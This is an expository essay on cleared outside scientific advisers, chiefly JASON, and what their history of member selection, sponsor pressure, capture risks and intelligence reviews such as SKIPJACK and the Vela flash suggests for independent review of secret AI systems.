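# Cleared Outside Scientific Advisers Such as JASON as a Precedent for Reviewing Secret AI

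## What cleared outside advisers are and how a JASON study runs

A cleared outside adviser is an expert with a US security clearance who advises the government part-time on secret work while employed elsewhere, usually at a university. Scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb took up this role in the 1940s, and the government has continued to ask similar experts to judge weapons, satellites and intelligence claims. The best-known group is JASON, a few dozen mostly academic scientists who spend part of each summer answering technical questions for federal agencies.

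The same need arises with secret AI, meaning models or programs whose existence, abilities or test results a government or a company withholds from the public. Parts of the National Security Agency had access to the frontier model Mythos 5 until the White House imposed limits in June 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). In February 2026, the Pentagon office that oversees responsible military use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions, GAO finds*). If ordinary reviewers cannot examine such a system, someone with access and no stake in it has to, and cleared advisers have been trying to review secret work in this way for about eighty years.

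### Criticism inside a secret program

Secret programs have few of the referees, rivals and failed replications that challenge weak claims in open science. JASON's members, who call themselves Jasons, told Finkbeiner (2011), in *JASON past, present, and future*, that nobody can send classified science out for peer review, that small, isolated communities of government scientists do the work, and that the result can lose touch with reality. The Jasons have an interest in believing this, since it is the reason to hire them, but the record has cases that fit. In 2008, staff of an intelligence committee asked JASON whether high-frequency gravitational waves mattered for national security, a question that a university physics department could probably have settled quickly. JASON answered that the proposed applications were fundamentally wrong and that no threat could exist, according to the abstract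 in the Federation of American Scientists' index, *JASON Defense Advisory Panel Reports*.

Insiders also have reasons to soften their criticism. One sponsor gave Finkbeiner a hypothetical example, because sponsors would not discuss real cases. An agency director wants a technology that turns out not to work. The director's own advisory board hesitates to end the work and recommends more research. The director suspects the board is being polite and takes the question to JASON. The example shows why an agency might pay for criticism of its own program.

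Secrecy also cuts programs off from each other. The physicist Lewis Branscomb, who joined JASON in the early 1960s, told the historian Finn Aaserud (*Lewis Branscomb*, 1986) that the group would hear from the Air Force one week and the Navy the next, and would tell each what it had learned from the other. The public record can shrink too. In August 2026 the Pentagon stopped issuing public weapons-testing reports (Terrill, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, 2026). Officials said cuts to the independent testing office would save money, while critics expected costly mistakes.

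Clearing outside advisers is meant to let them criticize secret work without exposing the secrets. A clearance is the government's judgment, after a background investigation, that it can trust a person with secrets up to a stated level, such as Secret or Top Secret. Nuclear weapon design has its own category, Restricted Data. Intelligence that could expose its sources or methods falls under "sensitive compartmented information", or SCI, and the most closely held military projects are "special access programs". The contractor that supports JASON must manage clearances that extend to both SCI and special access programs, according to Govly's *JASON Advisory Group Program Management, Logistics, and Security Support Services* (2026), a summary of a Pentagon contract notice.

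A clearance alone does not give someone access to secret information. Under the need-to-know rule, whoever controls the information must also judge that the person needs it for a particular task. This matters for outside review because the people making that judgment often belong to the program under review. Branscomb recalled that JASON members held the same clearance and that most of them attended most of the important briefings. The exception was the most contentious work of the period, a project on cutting North Vietnamese supply lines. It ran outside the summer study, most members could not see it, and Branscomb and others learned about it only later.

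A study's sponsor is the agency that commissions, pays for and receives it. The remit is the written question the panel has to answer, including any limits the sponsor sets. A remit can presuppose part of the answer. For a study published in 2004, JASON set out to recommend changes to sonar signals after whales had beached themselves near sonar exercises. The group reported that this was not yet possible because nobody understood how the sonar harmed the whales.

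### The main kinds of advisory body

Standing committees close to the top of government came first. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the General Advisory Committee of the Atomic Energy Commission, nine civilians whom the president appointed to advise on nuclear weapons and materials. In 1949 the committee opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, but President Truman went ahead anyway. The President's Science Advisory Committee, or PSAC, moved into the White House in 1957 after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Branscomb, who joined it in 1964, sat on its panel for strategic military affairs, which considered questions such as whether to build a limited missile defense. PSAC could argue about policy, and its chairman had access to the president, but its members came from a small circle. President Johnson wanted members from more parts of the country, and the 1964 intake appeared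 to meet that aim, but four of the new members had been graduate students together at Harvard.

The Defense Science Board, founded in 1956, served the Pentagon. The secretary of defense appointed its members, up to 45 in later years, for terms of one to four years, and they worked in task forces on subjects that the department or Congress requested. Finkbeiner noted that the scientists the department picks as advisers often come from the defense industry. In January 2026 the War Department (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, announced the board's merger with the Defense Innovation Board and blamed "indecisive overlapping groups" for delaying results. The successor, the Science, Technology and Innovation Board, describes its charge on its website as solving complex problems for the secretary and other senior officials, which sounds more like helping officials than criticizing them. The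 Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires official committees to have balanced membership and, with exceptions, open meetings. The new board has used the exceptions. The Department of Defense's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* announced three days of closed meetings in Huntsville, Alabama, in May 2026.

An agency or the White House can also convene a panel for one question and dissolve it afterward. President Eisenhower did this in 1954, when he asked James Killian, the president of MIT, to assemble scientists to study the danger of a surprise attack. Such a panel can have exactly the expertise that the problem needs. But the sponsor chooses the people and the question together, and no panel remains to check whether anyone followed the advice. Branscomb recalled that a physicist named Al Hill took on a White House study of the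 national laboratories that everyone expected to last six months. At the very next meeting, Hill presented a one-page grid of every recommendation one could think of against 14 earlier White House studies, with a cross in every box, and advised carrying out any one of them.

JASON grew out of a summer study too. In 1958 the physicists John Wheeler and Eugene Wigner and the economist Oskar Morgenstern ran Project 137, which introduced younger scientists to defense problems. Wheeler believed the country needed a national defense research laboratory, a plan he discusses at length in the interview *John Wheeler* (Aaserud, 1988). But he declined to run it, and so did Marvin Goldberger, another Project 137 physicist. Instead, in January 1960, about 20 physicists, mostly theorists, formed a looser and cheaper group that would work for the government in the summers and return to their universities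 in the fall. Goldberger became its first chairman, and his wife, Mildred Goldberger, named it after the Greek hero. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) funded the group, and the nonprofit Institute for Defense Analyses administered it. Another nonprofit, MITRE, administers it now.

JASON differs from the other bodies mainly in that its members choose their successors. Finkbeiner considered it "independent enough to divorce you", where "you" is the government. Branscomb thought it could hardly be a fully independent voice on policy, since it was an extension of the Institute for Defense Analyses and a vehicle of ARPA, and that its influence came mostly through friendships between individual Jasons and Pentagon officials. Both may be right, because they are describing different decades and Branscomb had policy in mind while Finkbeiner meant technical judgment.

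Branscomb did credit JASON with an indirect effect. In Branscomb's account, nobody could influence national security policy without a clearance and access, and most of the senior academic experts in arms control had learned the technical side of weapons at JASON. Goldberger described the group as a training ground for PSAC members, according to the summary of AIP's *Oral history interview with Marvin L. Goldberger* (1986). Clearing outsiders had produced people with enough technical knowledge to argue with the government later.

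### A JASON study from spring to October

Finkbeiner counted 30 to 40 scientists in JASON in 2011. By 2019 it had about 65 members, and it carried out 13 studies that year, more than half of them classified. The Pentagon put membership at about 70 in a May 2026 notice, reproduced in HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*.

*Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* (Aftergood, 2019) reports an official's explanation of how agencies contracted for JASON studies. MITRE held an umbrella contract with the Pentagon, and an agency that wanted a study placed a "task order" on it, in effect a small contract of its own. This arrangement let the Census Bureau and the Central Intelligence Agency use the same scientists. It also meant that one office could end every agency's access, as the Pentagon tried to do in 2019.

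JASON's leaders and the sponsor then agree on the study's scope. By Finkbeiner's account, a question has to be well defined, specific, answerable and useful, and the answer has to be technical; JASON stays out of policy. In Branscomb's time, the leaders negotiated the topics with staff at the Institute for Defense Analyses, who acted as intermediaries between the universities and Pentagon executives. The executives wanted the group to be useful but not too independent. Ordinary members found the work areas already set when they arrived. Congress sometimes supplies the question. It ordered the study behind JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026), on how long the plutonium cores of US nuclear weapons will last. At least once, in 2020, the group chose its own question without a sponsor and studied how universities could reopen their laboratories during the COVID-19 pandemic.

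In spring the members meet the sponsors and hear about the problems. They do the main work over about six weeks of summer in La Jolla, California. *JASON facilities requirements* (2021), a government specification, describes the setting, which for many years was Building 29 on the campus of General Atomics, a defense contractor. About 40 members are in residence, with up to three sharing an office. There are briefing rooms for ordinary classified work, a separate suite for SCI with a 60-seat room and ten computers for writing reports, and a small area where four people can work with Restricted Data. All the work has to be done in one building because the scientists cannot take the material home. As the government understood it, moving the site would require a vote of the members.

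Staff from the agencies, the armed services and the weapons laboratories give briefings, and the Jasons argue with them and then with each other. They prefer to calculate from first principles. During a study of hardened military sites, Branscomb got up to fetch a handbook because someone needed to know how well concrete conducts heat. Before he reached the door, a theorist had begun deriving the number at the board, and the result was within 30 percent of the correct value. This was partly showing off, but Branscomb had a serious reason for valuing it. The errors that matter in military analysis tend to be factors of a thousand, and someone who has derived a number can tell what happens when the designer switches to another material. However, six weeks was too short to prove some of the group's own ideas good or bad, and JASON rarely does experiments, so a study depends heavily on the information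 the briefers provide.

A small team writes each report. *Signatures of Aging Revisited* (Drell, Jeanloz and colleagues, 1998), a study of how nuclear weapon components deteriorate, lists two study leaders and seven contributors on its title page. Other members criticize the drafts, which is the closest that secret work can come to peer review. This criticism is rigorous in a group as competitive as the one Branscomb remembered, where members were embarrassed to have nothing to contribute. But the reviewers are still colleagues who may have attended the same briefings as the team.

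The report goes to the sponsor by October 1, and the sponsor then largely decides who reads it. Even the unclassified summary of *Plutonium Aging* carries a notice limiting distribution to the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads, and its contractors. The share of reports that are classified is therefore a poor guide to how much the public can see. The FAS index lists about half of JASON's reports as unclassified, while a separate FAS article described most of the group's products as classified or otherwise restricted. Both can be true because unclassified reports can still be restricted. The Department of Agriculture refused to release an unclassified JASON report on estimating crop production, saying it was part of internal deliberations. The government classified a previously unclassified 2018 report on satellite performance after someone requested it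 under the Freedom of Information Act.

### Five signs of capture

Independent challenge is review that can reach and deliver a conclusion the sponsor does not want. A review is captured when the interests of the body under review shape its membership, question, findings or publication. Nobody can observe capture directly, especially in secret work, but it should leave indirect evidence.

1. The sponsor picks the members. A sponsor may pick well, of course. The thing to look for is whether it can also leave out, or drop, the people most likely to object.
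2. The remit leaves out the dangerous part. A panel may answer its question perfectly and never touch the assumption on which the program depends.
3. Findings track what the sponsor already wanted. This is the hardest sign to read, because some programs are sound and an honest panel will approve them. A single favorable report means little. A long run of them, with no unwelcome finding on record, means more.
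4. The sponsor withholds the report. Some secrets are real, so the telling cases are those in which officials hold back unclassified findings, or keep a classified report from cleared people who have to decide something.
5. Unwelcome advice is punished: an adviser loses a clearance, or a group loses its contract, soon after saying the wrong thing. Timing alone does not prove the motive, and agencies seldom give one.

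An adviser could show none of these signs and still be biased. Branscomb thought that JASON tried to keep to technical questions, but that any policy slant in its work or priorities came from the academic left of center. That bias did not come from the Pentagon, but readers of JASON's reports should still allow for it.

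## Who chooses the members and what ties they have

JASON chooses its own members, which guards against a sponsor picking advisers who will agree with it. According to Finkbeiner, a self-appointed management issues the invitations, and anyone who accepts can stay as long as they like unless management asks them to leave. This is narrower than the common description of the rule, that members elect members. The physicist Roy Schwitters, a member since 1995, explained in Physics Today's *JASON Courts New Sponsor after DARPA Cancels Contract* (2002) that candidates must be distinguished in research and able to get a security clearance. The government cannot nominate candidates, but it can block them by denying a clearance.

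### What self-selection prevents and what it costs

In December 2020 FAS compared JASON with the Defense Business Board, another Pentagon advisory group. FAS wrote that the Trump administration had recently appointed political allies and people of doubtful qualifications to that board, and that nobody could do the same to JASON. It added that JASON could still be wrong despite its expertise and independence.

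A drawback of the rule is that people tend to recruit people like themselves. According to Palladium's *When Elite Physicists Advised Washington* (2022), America's leading physicists in the 1950s came from the same few graduate programs and taught at the same few universities, and many had worked together during the war on the atomic bomb or on radar. JASON's founders came from this community, and JASON did not invite a woman until 1983, when the astronomer Claire Max joined. In 2011, women made up about 10 percent of the members.

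JASON slowly broadened its membership. DARPA had moved into materials and computer science by the early 1970s, and JASON began to add people from outside physics, "after some acrimony" in Finkbeiner's words. By the end of the 1980s it had oceanographers, mathematicians and engineers. Biologists followed in the 1990s, and JASON ran training sessions to help them and the physicists work together, including lessons in DNA sequencing for the physicists. By 2011 only half of the members were physicists.

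Sponsors had some influence on JASON's choice of members. Gerald Joyce, a biochemist who was about to become JASON's head in 2011, planned to reduce each member's expertise to keywords and ask the regular sponsors which keywords they needed most. Sponsors could thus affect which fields JASON recruited from without naming anyone. Some such influence seems unavoidable, since a group that ignored its sponsors' needs would soon have nobody competent to answer their questions.

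Joyce had been a member for 14 years by then, still below the median length of service. Sponsors value long service because a member who has reviewed the same weapons program for 20 years can remember what its managers promised the last time. But that member may also be reluctant to admit that an earlier JASON report was wrong.

Few other bodies choose their own members and also work quickly on secret subjects. The National Academy of Sciences elects its own members, but it prefers unclassified studies and can take years to finish them. Finkbeiner thought the groups most similar to JASON were small academic ones such as Britain's Blackett Group and the US Information Science and Technology group. Their sponsors created them and help choose the members, who typically leave after a few years. These short terms bring in new people more often, but an adviser who hopes for another appointment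 has a reason to soften criticism of the sponsor.

Of about 100 JASON members over the years, 43 had won election to the National Academy of Sciences and 11 had won Nobel Prizes, according to the announcement of a talk on Finkbeiner's *The Jasons*. These honors are for research, and a brilliant theorist may still know little about how a factory or an army works.

### The break with DARPA in 2002

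In late 2001, DARPA, which had funded much of JASON's work for 42 years, insisted that the group admit three people, two Silicon Valley executives and an engineer. JASON's members discussed the candidates, decided that they did not meet the group's standards and refused. By Finkbeiner's account, DARPA replied that it supplied nearly half of JASON's budget and also passed along other agencies' money, and that JASON would lose both unless it accepted the three. JASON still refused, and DARPA canceled the contract.

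The DARPA agreement was worth $1.5 million, while JASON's leaders hoped for about $3.5 million a year from all its sponsors. Losing the payment channel was therefore worse than losing DARPA's own money, because the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies still wanted studies but had no way to pay for them.

A DARPA spokesperson said the group focused too heavily on physics and could not adjust to the post-Cold War world. Schwitters called this "nonsense" and pointed to the biologists, chemists, computer scientists and engineers JASON had added. Several members believed DARPA wanted some control over the group's agenda, and congressional staff told Physics Today that people in Congress widely saw the move as political. DARPA declined to discuss the membership dispute, so most of the available information comes from JASON's members and friends.

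DARPA's complaint had some basis. JASON had about 50 members in 2002, all tenured professors at major research universities, according to Physics Today's *JASON Back in Business with New Defense Contract* (2002). Someone who had run a chip company for 20 years might have known things that none of them did, and a standard based on distinction in research would tend to exclude that person. But DARPA could have asked JASON to find more computer engineers. Instead, it demanded three particular people, and Schwitters described the offer as take it or leave it. That looks more like an attempt to control the group than to broaden it.

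Steven Koonin, JASON's chairman and the provost of Caltech, said he was surprised by how many people with no direct connection to the group came forward to support it. One was Representative Rush Holt of New Jersey, a physicist who had met with the group. AIP's *Rep. Holt Expresses Concern Over DOD Decision to Disband JASON* (2002) reprints Holt's March 26 letter to House defense leaders, sent less than a week before the deadline for arranging JASON's spring meeting. Holt argued that letting the Defense Department choose the members would compromise the objectivity of their advice. Inside the Pentagon, the secretary of defense's office asked the research and engineering office, which was directly above DARPA, to assess whether JASON was worth keeping.

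That office decided that it was. On May 10 it signed a $3.3 million contract that ran to the end of the year, with MITRE again as manager. The figure presumably included money from other agencies, because Koonin had expected the office's own share to be somewhat less than DARPA's $1.5 million. JASON had about 15 studies waiting and met in La Jolla that June as usual.

JASON had kept its rule but lost its oldest sponsor. No law had protected the group. It survived because a higher office disagreed with DARPA and because prominent people made phone calls. A less famous group might have had to accept the three members or close. Finkbeiner wrote in 2011 that JASON's position seemed secure, but in 2019 the Pentagon's research and engineering office, which had rescued the group, tried to drop it.

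### Pay and repeat customers

The Defense Department paid the Jasons, so Holt went too far in writing that self-selection ensured that their decisions did not rest on any obligation to the department. In 2004 JASON members received $850 a day, so someone who worked five days a week for the full six weeks would have earned about $25,500. A tenured professor could afford to lose that income. Finkbeiner considered it a large amount but noted that members could make ten times as much by consulting for industry.

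JASON's origins were partly financial. Many academic physicists in the 1950s more than doubled their salaries by consulting for the Defense Department in the summer, according to Palladium. The work came through defense contractors, who made twice as much from it as the physicists did. A few physicists at Berkeley decided to bypass the contractors and set up their own company, Theoretical Physics Incorporated. JASON grew partly out of that plan, although it ended up working through a nonprofit intermediary.

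Financial pressure is probably greater on the group than on any one member. Joyce described JASON as "sort of a collective independent contractor" that billed by the hour, with a budget equal to the sum of its studies. A group funded this way needs repeat customers. In 2011 it had five to ten sponsors and more requests than it could accept. About 40 percent of its questions came from a changing set of agencies, and the rest from the Department of Energy, the Pentagon's research office and the intelligence agencies. With that many customers, JASON could risk annoying one, unless it was the one holding the main contract. By 2020, however, FAS described the demand for evaluations like JASON's as limited.

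Members may have other ties, such as research grants from the Pentagon or consulting work for a company whose product JASON is reviewing. People outside the government have little chance of checking for these ties. FAS's *The Secret History of the JASONs* notes that JASON does not publicize its membership and that its meetings are closed. Finkbeiner managed to interview 36 Jasons for her book, about half of the group. A sponsor can ask about conflicts of interest before a study starts, but readers of the finished report usually have to trust that the sponsor did so.

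### Team B: outsiders chosen for their views

Independence from the agency under review does not make a panel accurate. In 1976 the director of the CIA, George H. W. Bush, agreed to let panels of outside experts use the agency's classified data on Soviet forces to write estimates that would compete with its own. The president's outside intelligence advisers had been urging this experiment. The best-known panel, usually called Team B, studied Soviet strategic aims. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led it, and the participants included Paul Nitze, a former arms control negotiator, and Daniel Graham, a retired general who had run the Defense Intelligence Agency. The panel stated openly in its report that the organizers had picked people who took a more pessimistic view of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did.

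Team B duly concluded that the CIA had underestimated the threat. Several of its own estimates later proved wrong, and in the same direction:

- It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. The actual number was about 235.
- It found no evidence that the Soviets had a working system for detecting submarines without using sound. It suggested that they might have deployed one anyway, and that the Americans had failed to notice. No such system ever came to light.
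- It described a military buildup that economic limits would do little to slow. In 1983 the CIA concluded that Soviet spending on new weapons had barely grown since 1976.

Pipes defended the exercise for decades. He argued that CIA analysts had assumed Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. The agency had in fact underestimated the growth of the Soviet missile force in the 1960s. This was a good reason to invite a challenge, but not to fill the panel with people who already agreed on the answer. A Senate committee that reviewed the exercise in 1978 objected that the panel represented only one segment of opinion.

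A panel can be independent of the agency it reviews and still tell the people who chose it what they want to hear. Team B's members, like the Jasons, had clearances, outside jobs and access to the secret data, and they had no need to please the CIA's analysts. But they were chosen by people who wanted a gloomier estimate, and no member was likely to argue the other side.

### The contractor route and Project Meridian

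The Federal Advisory Committee Act was meant to deal with some of these problems. It applies to groups that include outsiders and are set up or used by a federal agency to get advice. Such a committee needs a charter, a defined purpose, balanced membership, open meetings and, with exceptions, public records.

The government pays MITRE for JASON's work, and JASON's scientists choose their own colleagues. Because the government does not formally appoint a committee, JASON falls outside the Federal Advisory Committee Act. The federal appeals court in Washington accepted a similar arrangement in *Food Chemical News v. Young* (1990), holding that a panel of experts assembled by a private contractor for the Food and Drug Administration was not a committee of that agency.

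An agency normally appoints the members of its official committees, so bringing JASON under the act could give the Pentagon the power over membership that DARPA wanted in 2002. The act did not stop the administration from putting its allies on the Defense Business Board. But because JASON works through a contractor, it has no legal duty to balance its membership or show the public how it works. This arrangement is easier to defend when the sponsor plays no part in choosing the members.

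MITRE also manages Project Meridian, a 120-day study of future weapons, but the sponsor chose its leaders. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth commissioned the study on September 30, 2026. He named three people to lead it under the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael. They were Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX is a major defense contractor; Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril; and Newt Gingrich, a former speaker of the House. The group met behind closed doors on September 30 and October 1, and its findings are due by January 28, 2027.

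Three watchdog groups, CREW, Public Citizen and POGO, sued on November 2. Their *Complaint* (2026) asks the court to set aside the memorandum that created the project and to stop its work until it complies with the act. The groups argue that the membership is unbalanced because no member is likely to stress the public risks and costs of relying on AI in war. Their objection also covers members without financial interests, such as Gingrich. *Pentagon Pete's New Project Slammed as Brazen Self-Dealing* (Forster, 2026) reports that he is a close ally of President Trump.

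The plaintiffs also allege serious conflicts of interest and say that Hegseth's memorandum has no provisions on them. Nineteen of the 21 members work in the private sector, according to Federal News Network's *Pentagon sued over its Project Meridian advisory committee* (2026), and they include executives or directors of Oracle, Axon and the defense contractor Parsons. SpaceX has received more than $8 billion in defense contracts in 2026 alone, and Anduril has secured about $25 billion. By comparison, the program that paid for JASON's studies cost about $35 million over five years, Inside Defense reported in 2019.

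The dispute over contractor status is the closest to JASON's case. Scott Amey, general counsel of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), accused the Pentagon and MITRE of presenting the project as a contractor's study, when the memorandum describes the work of a committee. POGO had asked for a seat on the panel and received no answer, so it has an interest in the outcome.

A Pentagon spokesperson said before the suit that MITRE was responsible for the analysis and recommendations and applied safeguards against conflicts of interest, according to The Dispute Index's *Project Meridian lawsuit* (2026). The statement came while NPR was preparing McQue and Bowman's *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries* (2026). The department did not say whether Musk and Luckey were contractors or special government employees, who are temporary federal staff. The distinction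 matters because a criminal statute generally bars federal employees, including temporary ones, from working on matters that affect their own finances unless they have a waiver or exemption.

POGO's *Watchdogs Seek Ruling to Halt Pentagon Panel Stacked with Defense Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that on November 16 the plaintiffs asked the court to halt the project and order the Pentagon to preserve its records. The government may have procedural defenses. In a 2025 case under the same act, it argued that the law gives private parties no right to sue and that the plaintiffs had not shown there was a committee that had a fixed membership or advised as a group, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Public Citizen, Inc. v. Trump*. The fixed-membership argument looks harder to make for Meridian, whose member list is public.

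MITRE's role does not give Meridian the kind of independence that JASON has, whatever the court decides about the law. MITRE may well write the final report and screen it for conflicts, but the defense secretary chose Meridian's leaders, and some of them sell the kinds of weapons the report will discuss.

### "Science Against the People"

Some critics thought JASON's independence was an illusion no matter who chose its members. In 1972 the Berkeley physicist Charles Schwartz and others published *Science Against the People*, a pamphlet about JASON. The Pentagon Papers, a leaked history of the Vietnam War, had shown the year before that Jasons helped conceive an electronic barrier against North Vietnamese supply lines. *Science Against the People* argued that professors who accept clearances and military work become part of the military establishment. It also objected to the authority that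 secrets give them, because in any argument about a weapon, someone with a clearance can reply that the critics do not know the real facts, and the critics cannot answer.

Self-selection does not answer this charge, because someone who objects to secret military research on principle will not apply for a clearance. Every member has therefore already accepted the basic arrangement. JASON's critics were often angry. Someone burned down the garage of Gordon MacDonald, a member who was not a hawk, and protesters called the physicist Richard Garwin a "baby killer".

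Members had several replies. Branscomb said that influence required a clearance, which implied that scientists who stayed outside avoided complicity but had no effect. Others pointed to arms control. Many of the first Jasons had worked on the atomic bomb or studied under people who had, and they felt a duty to help control it. Their early studies covered questions such as how to tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, which a government needs to know before it can trust a test ban. In 2011, Joyce still spoke of feeling "responsible to the heritage".

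Some military officials also thought that JASON leaned the other way. Gizmodo's *Pentagon Pulls Funding for Team of Academics Who Work* reports that Steve Lukasik, a former director of DARPA, called the Jasons "peaceniks". Complaints from both sides do not prove that JASON was neutral, because it could have served the military on one study and its own politics on the next.

In 1967 four scientists connected with JASON, including Steven Weinberg, wrote a secret report on the likely effects of using American tactical nuclear weapons in Southeast Asia. They concluded that it would be a disaster for American interests. Weinberg later admitted that the four had expected roughly this conclusion from the start. He would not otherwise have helped write the report, for ethical reasons that were left out of it. This is good evidence against the charge that cleared professors simply serve the generals,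 but it is also uncomfortably close to what was wrong with Team B. The report's argument could still be sound, though, and its readers could check the reasoning.

Schwartz's charge is strongest where the Jasons acted as inventors. Holt's 2002 letter defending them praised their method of communicating with submarines by extremely long radio waves and their techniques for telling incoming missiles from decoys. These were contributions to weapons programs, and the members who made them had a stake in their success. When JASON later reviewed missile defense, it was judging a field its own members had helped build.

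## What the panel is asked and what it is shown: three intelligence cases

Team B's organizers determined its conclusion by choosing its members. A sponsor can also determine a panel's conclusion, sometimes unintentionally, through the question it asks and the evidence it supplies, even when the panelists are honest and have no stake in the result. Three intelligence reviews illustrate this. In 1993 outside cryptographers vouched for a secret cipher. In 1980 a White House panel judged that a suspected nuclear test was probably something else. From 2018 JASON studied the illnesses among American officials that became known as Havana syndrome.

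### The SKIPJACK cipher, 1993

In April 1993 the White House announced a plan to give Americans strong encryption that the police could still unlock with legal authority. The plan depended on a chip called Clipper, which scrambled communications with SKIPJACK, a cipher that the National Security Agency (NSA) had designed and classified Secret. Cryptographers usually trust a cipher only after outsiders have tried publicly to break it and failed, and a secret cipher can't be tested that way. The president therefore promised that "respected experts from outside the government" would see the details, assess the cipher's capabilities and report their findings publicly. The National Institute of Standards and Technology invited 11 people, six of whom declined. Reviewers had to obtain clearances and agree to speak publicly without revealing how the cipher worked.

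The five who accepted described their work in an interim report, *SKIPJACK Review* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993). Some were closer to the project than others. Ernest Brickell worked at the government-owned Sandia National Laboratories, and David Maher of AT&T was helping to put the chip into an AT&T telephone device. The group met for three days in June and three in July at a center run by the Institute for Defense Analyses, JASON's first administrator. The group published the report on July 28, five weeks after its first meeting.

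The reviewers had good access to SKIPJACK. Its designer explained the whole algorithm and the reason for each feature, and they wrote that NSA staff gave them the information they requested. They then considered the two basic ways of breaking a cipher.

The first way to break SKIPJACK is to try every key. Its keys were 80 bits long, against 56 bits for DES, the public standard of the time. Each extra bit doubles the work, so SKIPJACK had 2^24 times as many keys. If the cost of computing halves every 18 months, 24 halvings take 36 years. The reviewers concluded that it would take that long for SKIPJACK to become as cheap to break this way as DES was in 1993.

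The second way is to find a shortcut. The reviewers tested whether SKIPJACK's output looked random, tried two suspiciously regular keys, and looked for a symmetry that halves the work of attacking DES. They also checked it against differential cryptanalysis, in which an attacker encrypts pairs of messages with a chosen difference and studies how that difference affects the encrypted output. They found no weakness and concluded that there was "no significant risk" of a shortcut.

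That conclusion relied heavily on what the NSA told the reviewers. A full evaluation would have taken many years of expert work, so they concentrated on the agency's own design and evaluation process. The head of the NSA's evaluation team told them that dozens of people had tried to break SKIPJACK, many for at least a year. The reviewers ran their statistical tests on an NSA supercomputer with help from NSA programmers. A check by five people of an agency's account of its own testing is much weaker evidence than five years of hostile attacks by outsiders, though that doesn't make the conclusion wrong.

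The interim report also covered only the cipher. With each message, a Clipper chip sent a "law enforcement access field", or LEAF, which contained the message's key in encrypted form. Two escrow agents each held half of what the police needed to decrypt that key. Brickell and colleagues wrote that the security of the communications depended on all these parts. Some were still being designed, so they put off judging the whole system until the final report. They stated this limit on the first page.

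In 1994 Matt Blaze, a cryptographer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in the part they had put off. A receiving chip would not decrypt a message unless its LEAF passed a check, but the checksum was only 16 bits long, so a made-up LEAF had one chance in 65,536 of passing. Blaze calculated that finding one that passed, by trying random LEAFs on a prototype device, would take about 42 minutes on average. That is too slow for most phone calls but not for messages prepared in advance. The message would still have SKIPJACK's full protection, but the police could not use the false LEAF to decrypt it.

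This flaw did not affect the cipher, so it does not show that the reviewers were wrong about SKIPJACK. But NSA staff had briefed them on the LEAF's structure at their first meeting, and they might well have found such a simple attack if their first report had covered the LEAF. The flaw also weakened a reason for keeping SKIPJACK secret. Brickell and colleagues had accepted that publishing the cipher would let people build devices that worked with genuine Clipper chips while avoiding police access. Blaze did nearly the same with the government's own hardware, without knowing the cipher.

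The government published SKIPJACK on June 24, 1998, and outsiders could finally attack it. By July 2, *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-3XOR in 2^20 time using 2^9 chosen plaintexts* (Biham, Biryukov and colleagues, 1998) had shown how to break a version that lacked just 3 of the original's 320 exclusive-or operations, a basic way of mixing bits. Biham, Biryukov and Adi Shamir later found a way to recover the key from a version with 31 of the cipher's 32 rounds, slightly faster than by trying every possible key.

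The attack did not extend to the full 32 rounds, so the panel's finding about shortcuts still held, as did its claim that the cipher's strength did not depend on secrecy. But a one-round margin makes cryptographers nervous, because attacks tend to improve. The NSA may have known exactly how many rounds it needed, or it may have been lucky. The panel could hardly have found out in five weeks, and the 31-round attack used a method that academic cryptographers developed after 1993. Still, readers of the phrase "no significant risk" would not have guessed that the margin was so thin.

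### The Vela flash, 1979

On September 22, 1979, an aging American Vela satellite recorded two pulses of light from a region 3,000 miles across that included the southern tip of Africa and parts of the South Atlantic, the Indian Ocean and Antarctica. Vela satellites carried light sensors to detect this pattern. When a nuclear bomb explodes in the air, the fireball flashes, dims as its shock front turns opaque and hides the hot interior, and brightens again as the front clears. Vela satellites had recorded 41 such double flashes before, and other evidence had confirmed every one as a nuclear explosion, according to the National Security Archive's *The Vela Incident* (2006).

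The CIA first asked three scientists for a quick opinion: Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory; Steve Lukasik, the former DARPA director; and Richard Garwin. *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event* (Burr and Cohen, 2016) reports from declassified files that in October they found the signals consistent with a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere. Garwin put the odds at two to one in favor of an explosion. He proposed that a larger group look in particular at whether a combination of natural events could have produced the signal, and named four skeptical physicists who might do it.

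Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser, convened a panel of eight at the end of the month. Jack Ruina, an MIT engineer and friend of Press who had once run ARPA, chaired it. The members included Garwin and at least two of the four physicists on his list, Luis Alvarez and Wolfgang Panofsky.

The panel's charter, *Nuclear Explosion Panel*, set a broad question: "whether or not a nuclear explosion occurred in the South Atlantic on September 22". The specific tasks leaned toward non-nuclear explanations. The panel was to investigate first whether the signal had a natural origin, then whether the satellite had malfunctioned, and only then review data that might corroborate the signal. An interim report was due at the end of the first meeting, on November 1 and 2, and a final one perhaps a month or two later.

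This order was reasonable, since the CIA's scientists had already supported the nuclear explanation and somebody had to test the alternatives. But the panel formed a view quickly. On November 9, when the panel had met once, *Evening Report* (1979), a note from the White House science office, described it as somewhat skeptical that the flash was nuclear.

In January 1980, Press told colleagues that the panel could not determine the cause (Press 1980, *South Atlantic Event*). The panel's final report, dated May 23, concluded that the signal was probably not from a nuclear explosion. Forwarding the report to the CIA, Press listed the panel's reasons: there was no persuasive corroborating evidence, some earlier non-nuclear Vela signals had shared features with nuclear ones, and the flash had discrepancies that no known explosion had shown (Press 1980, *Possible South Atlantic Nuclear Explosion*).

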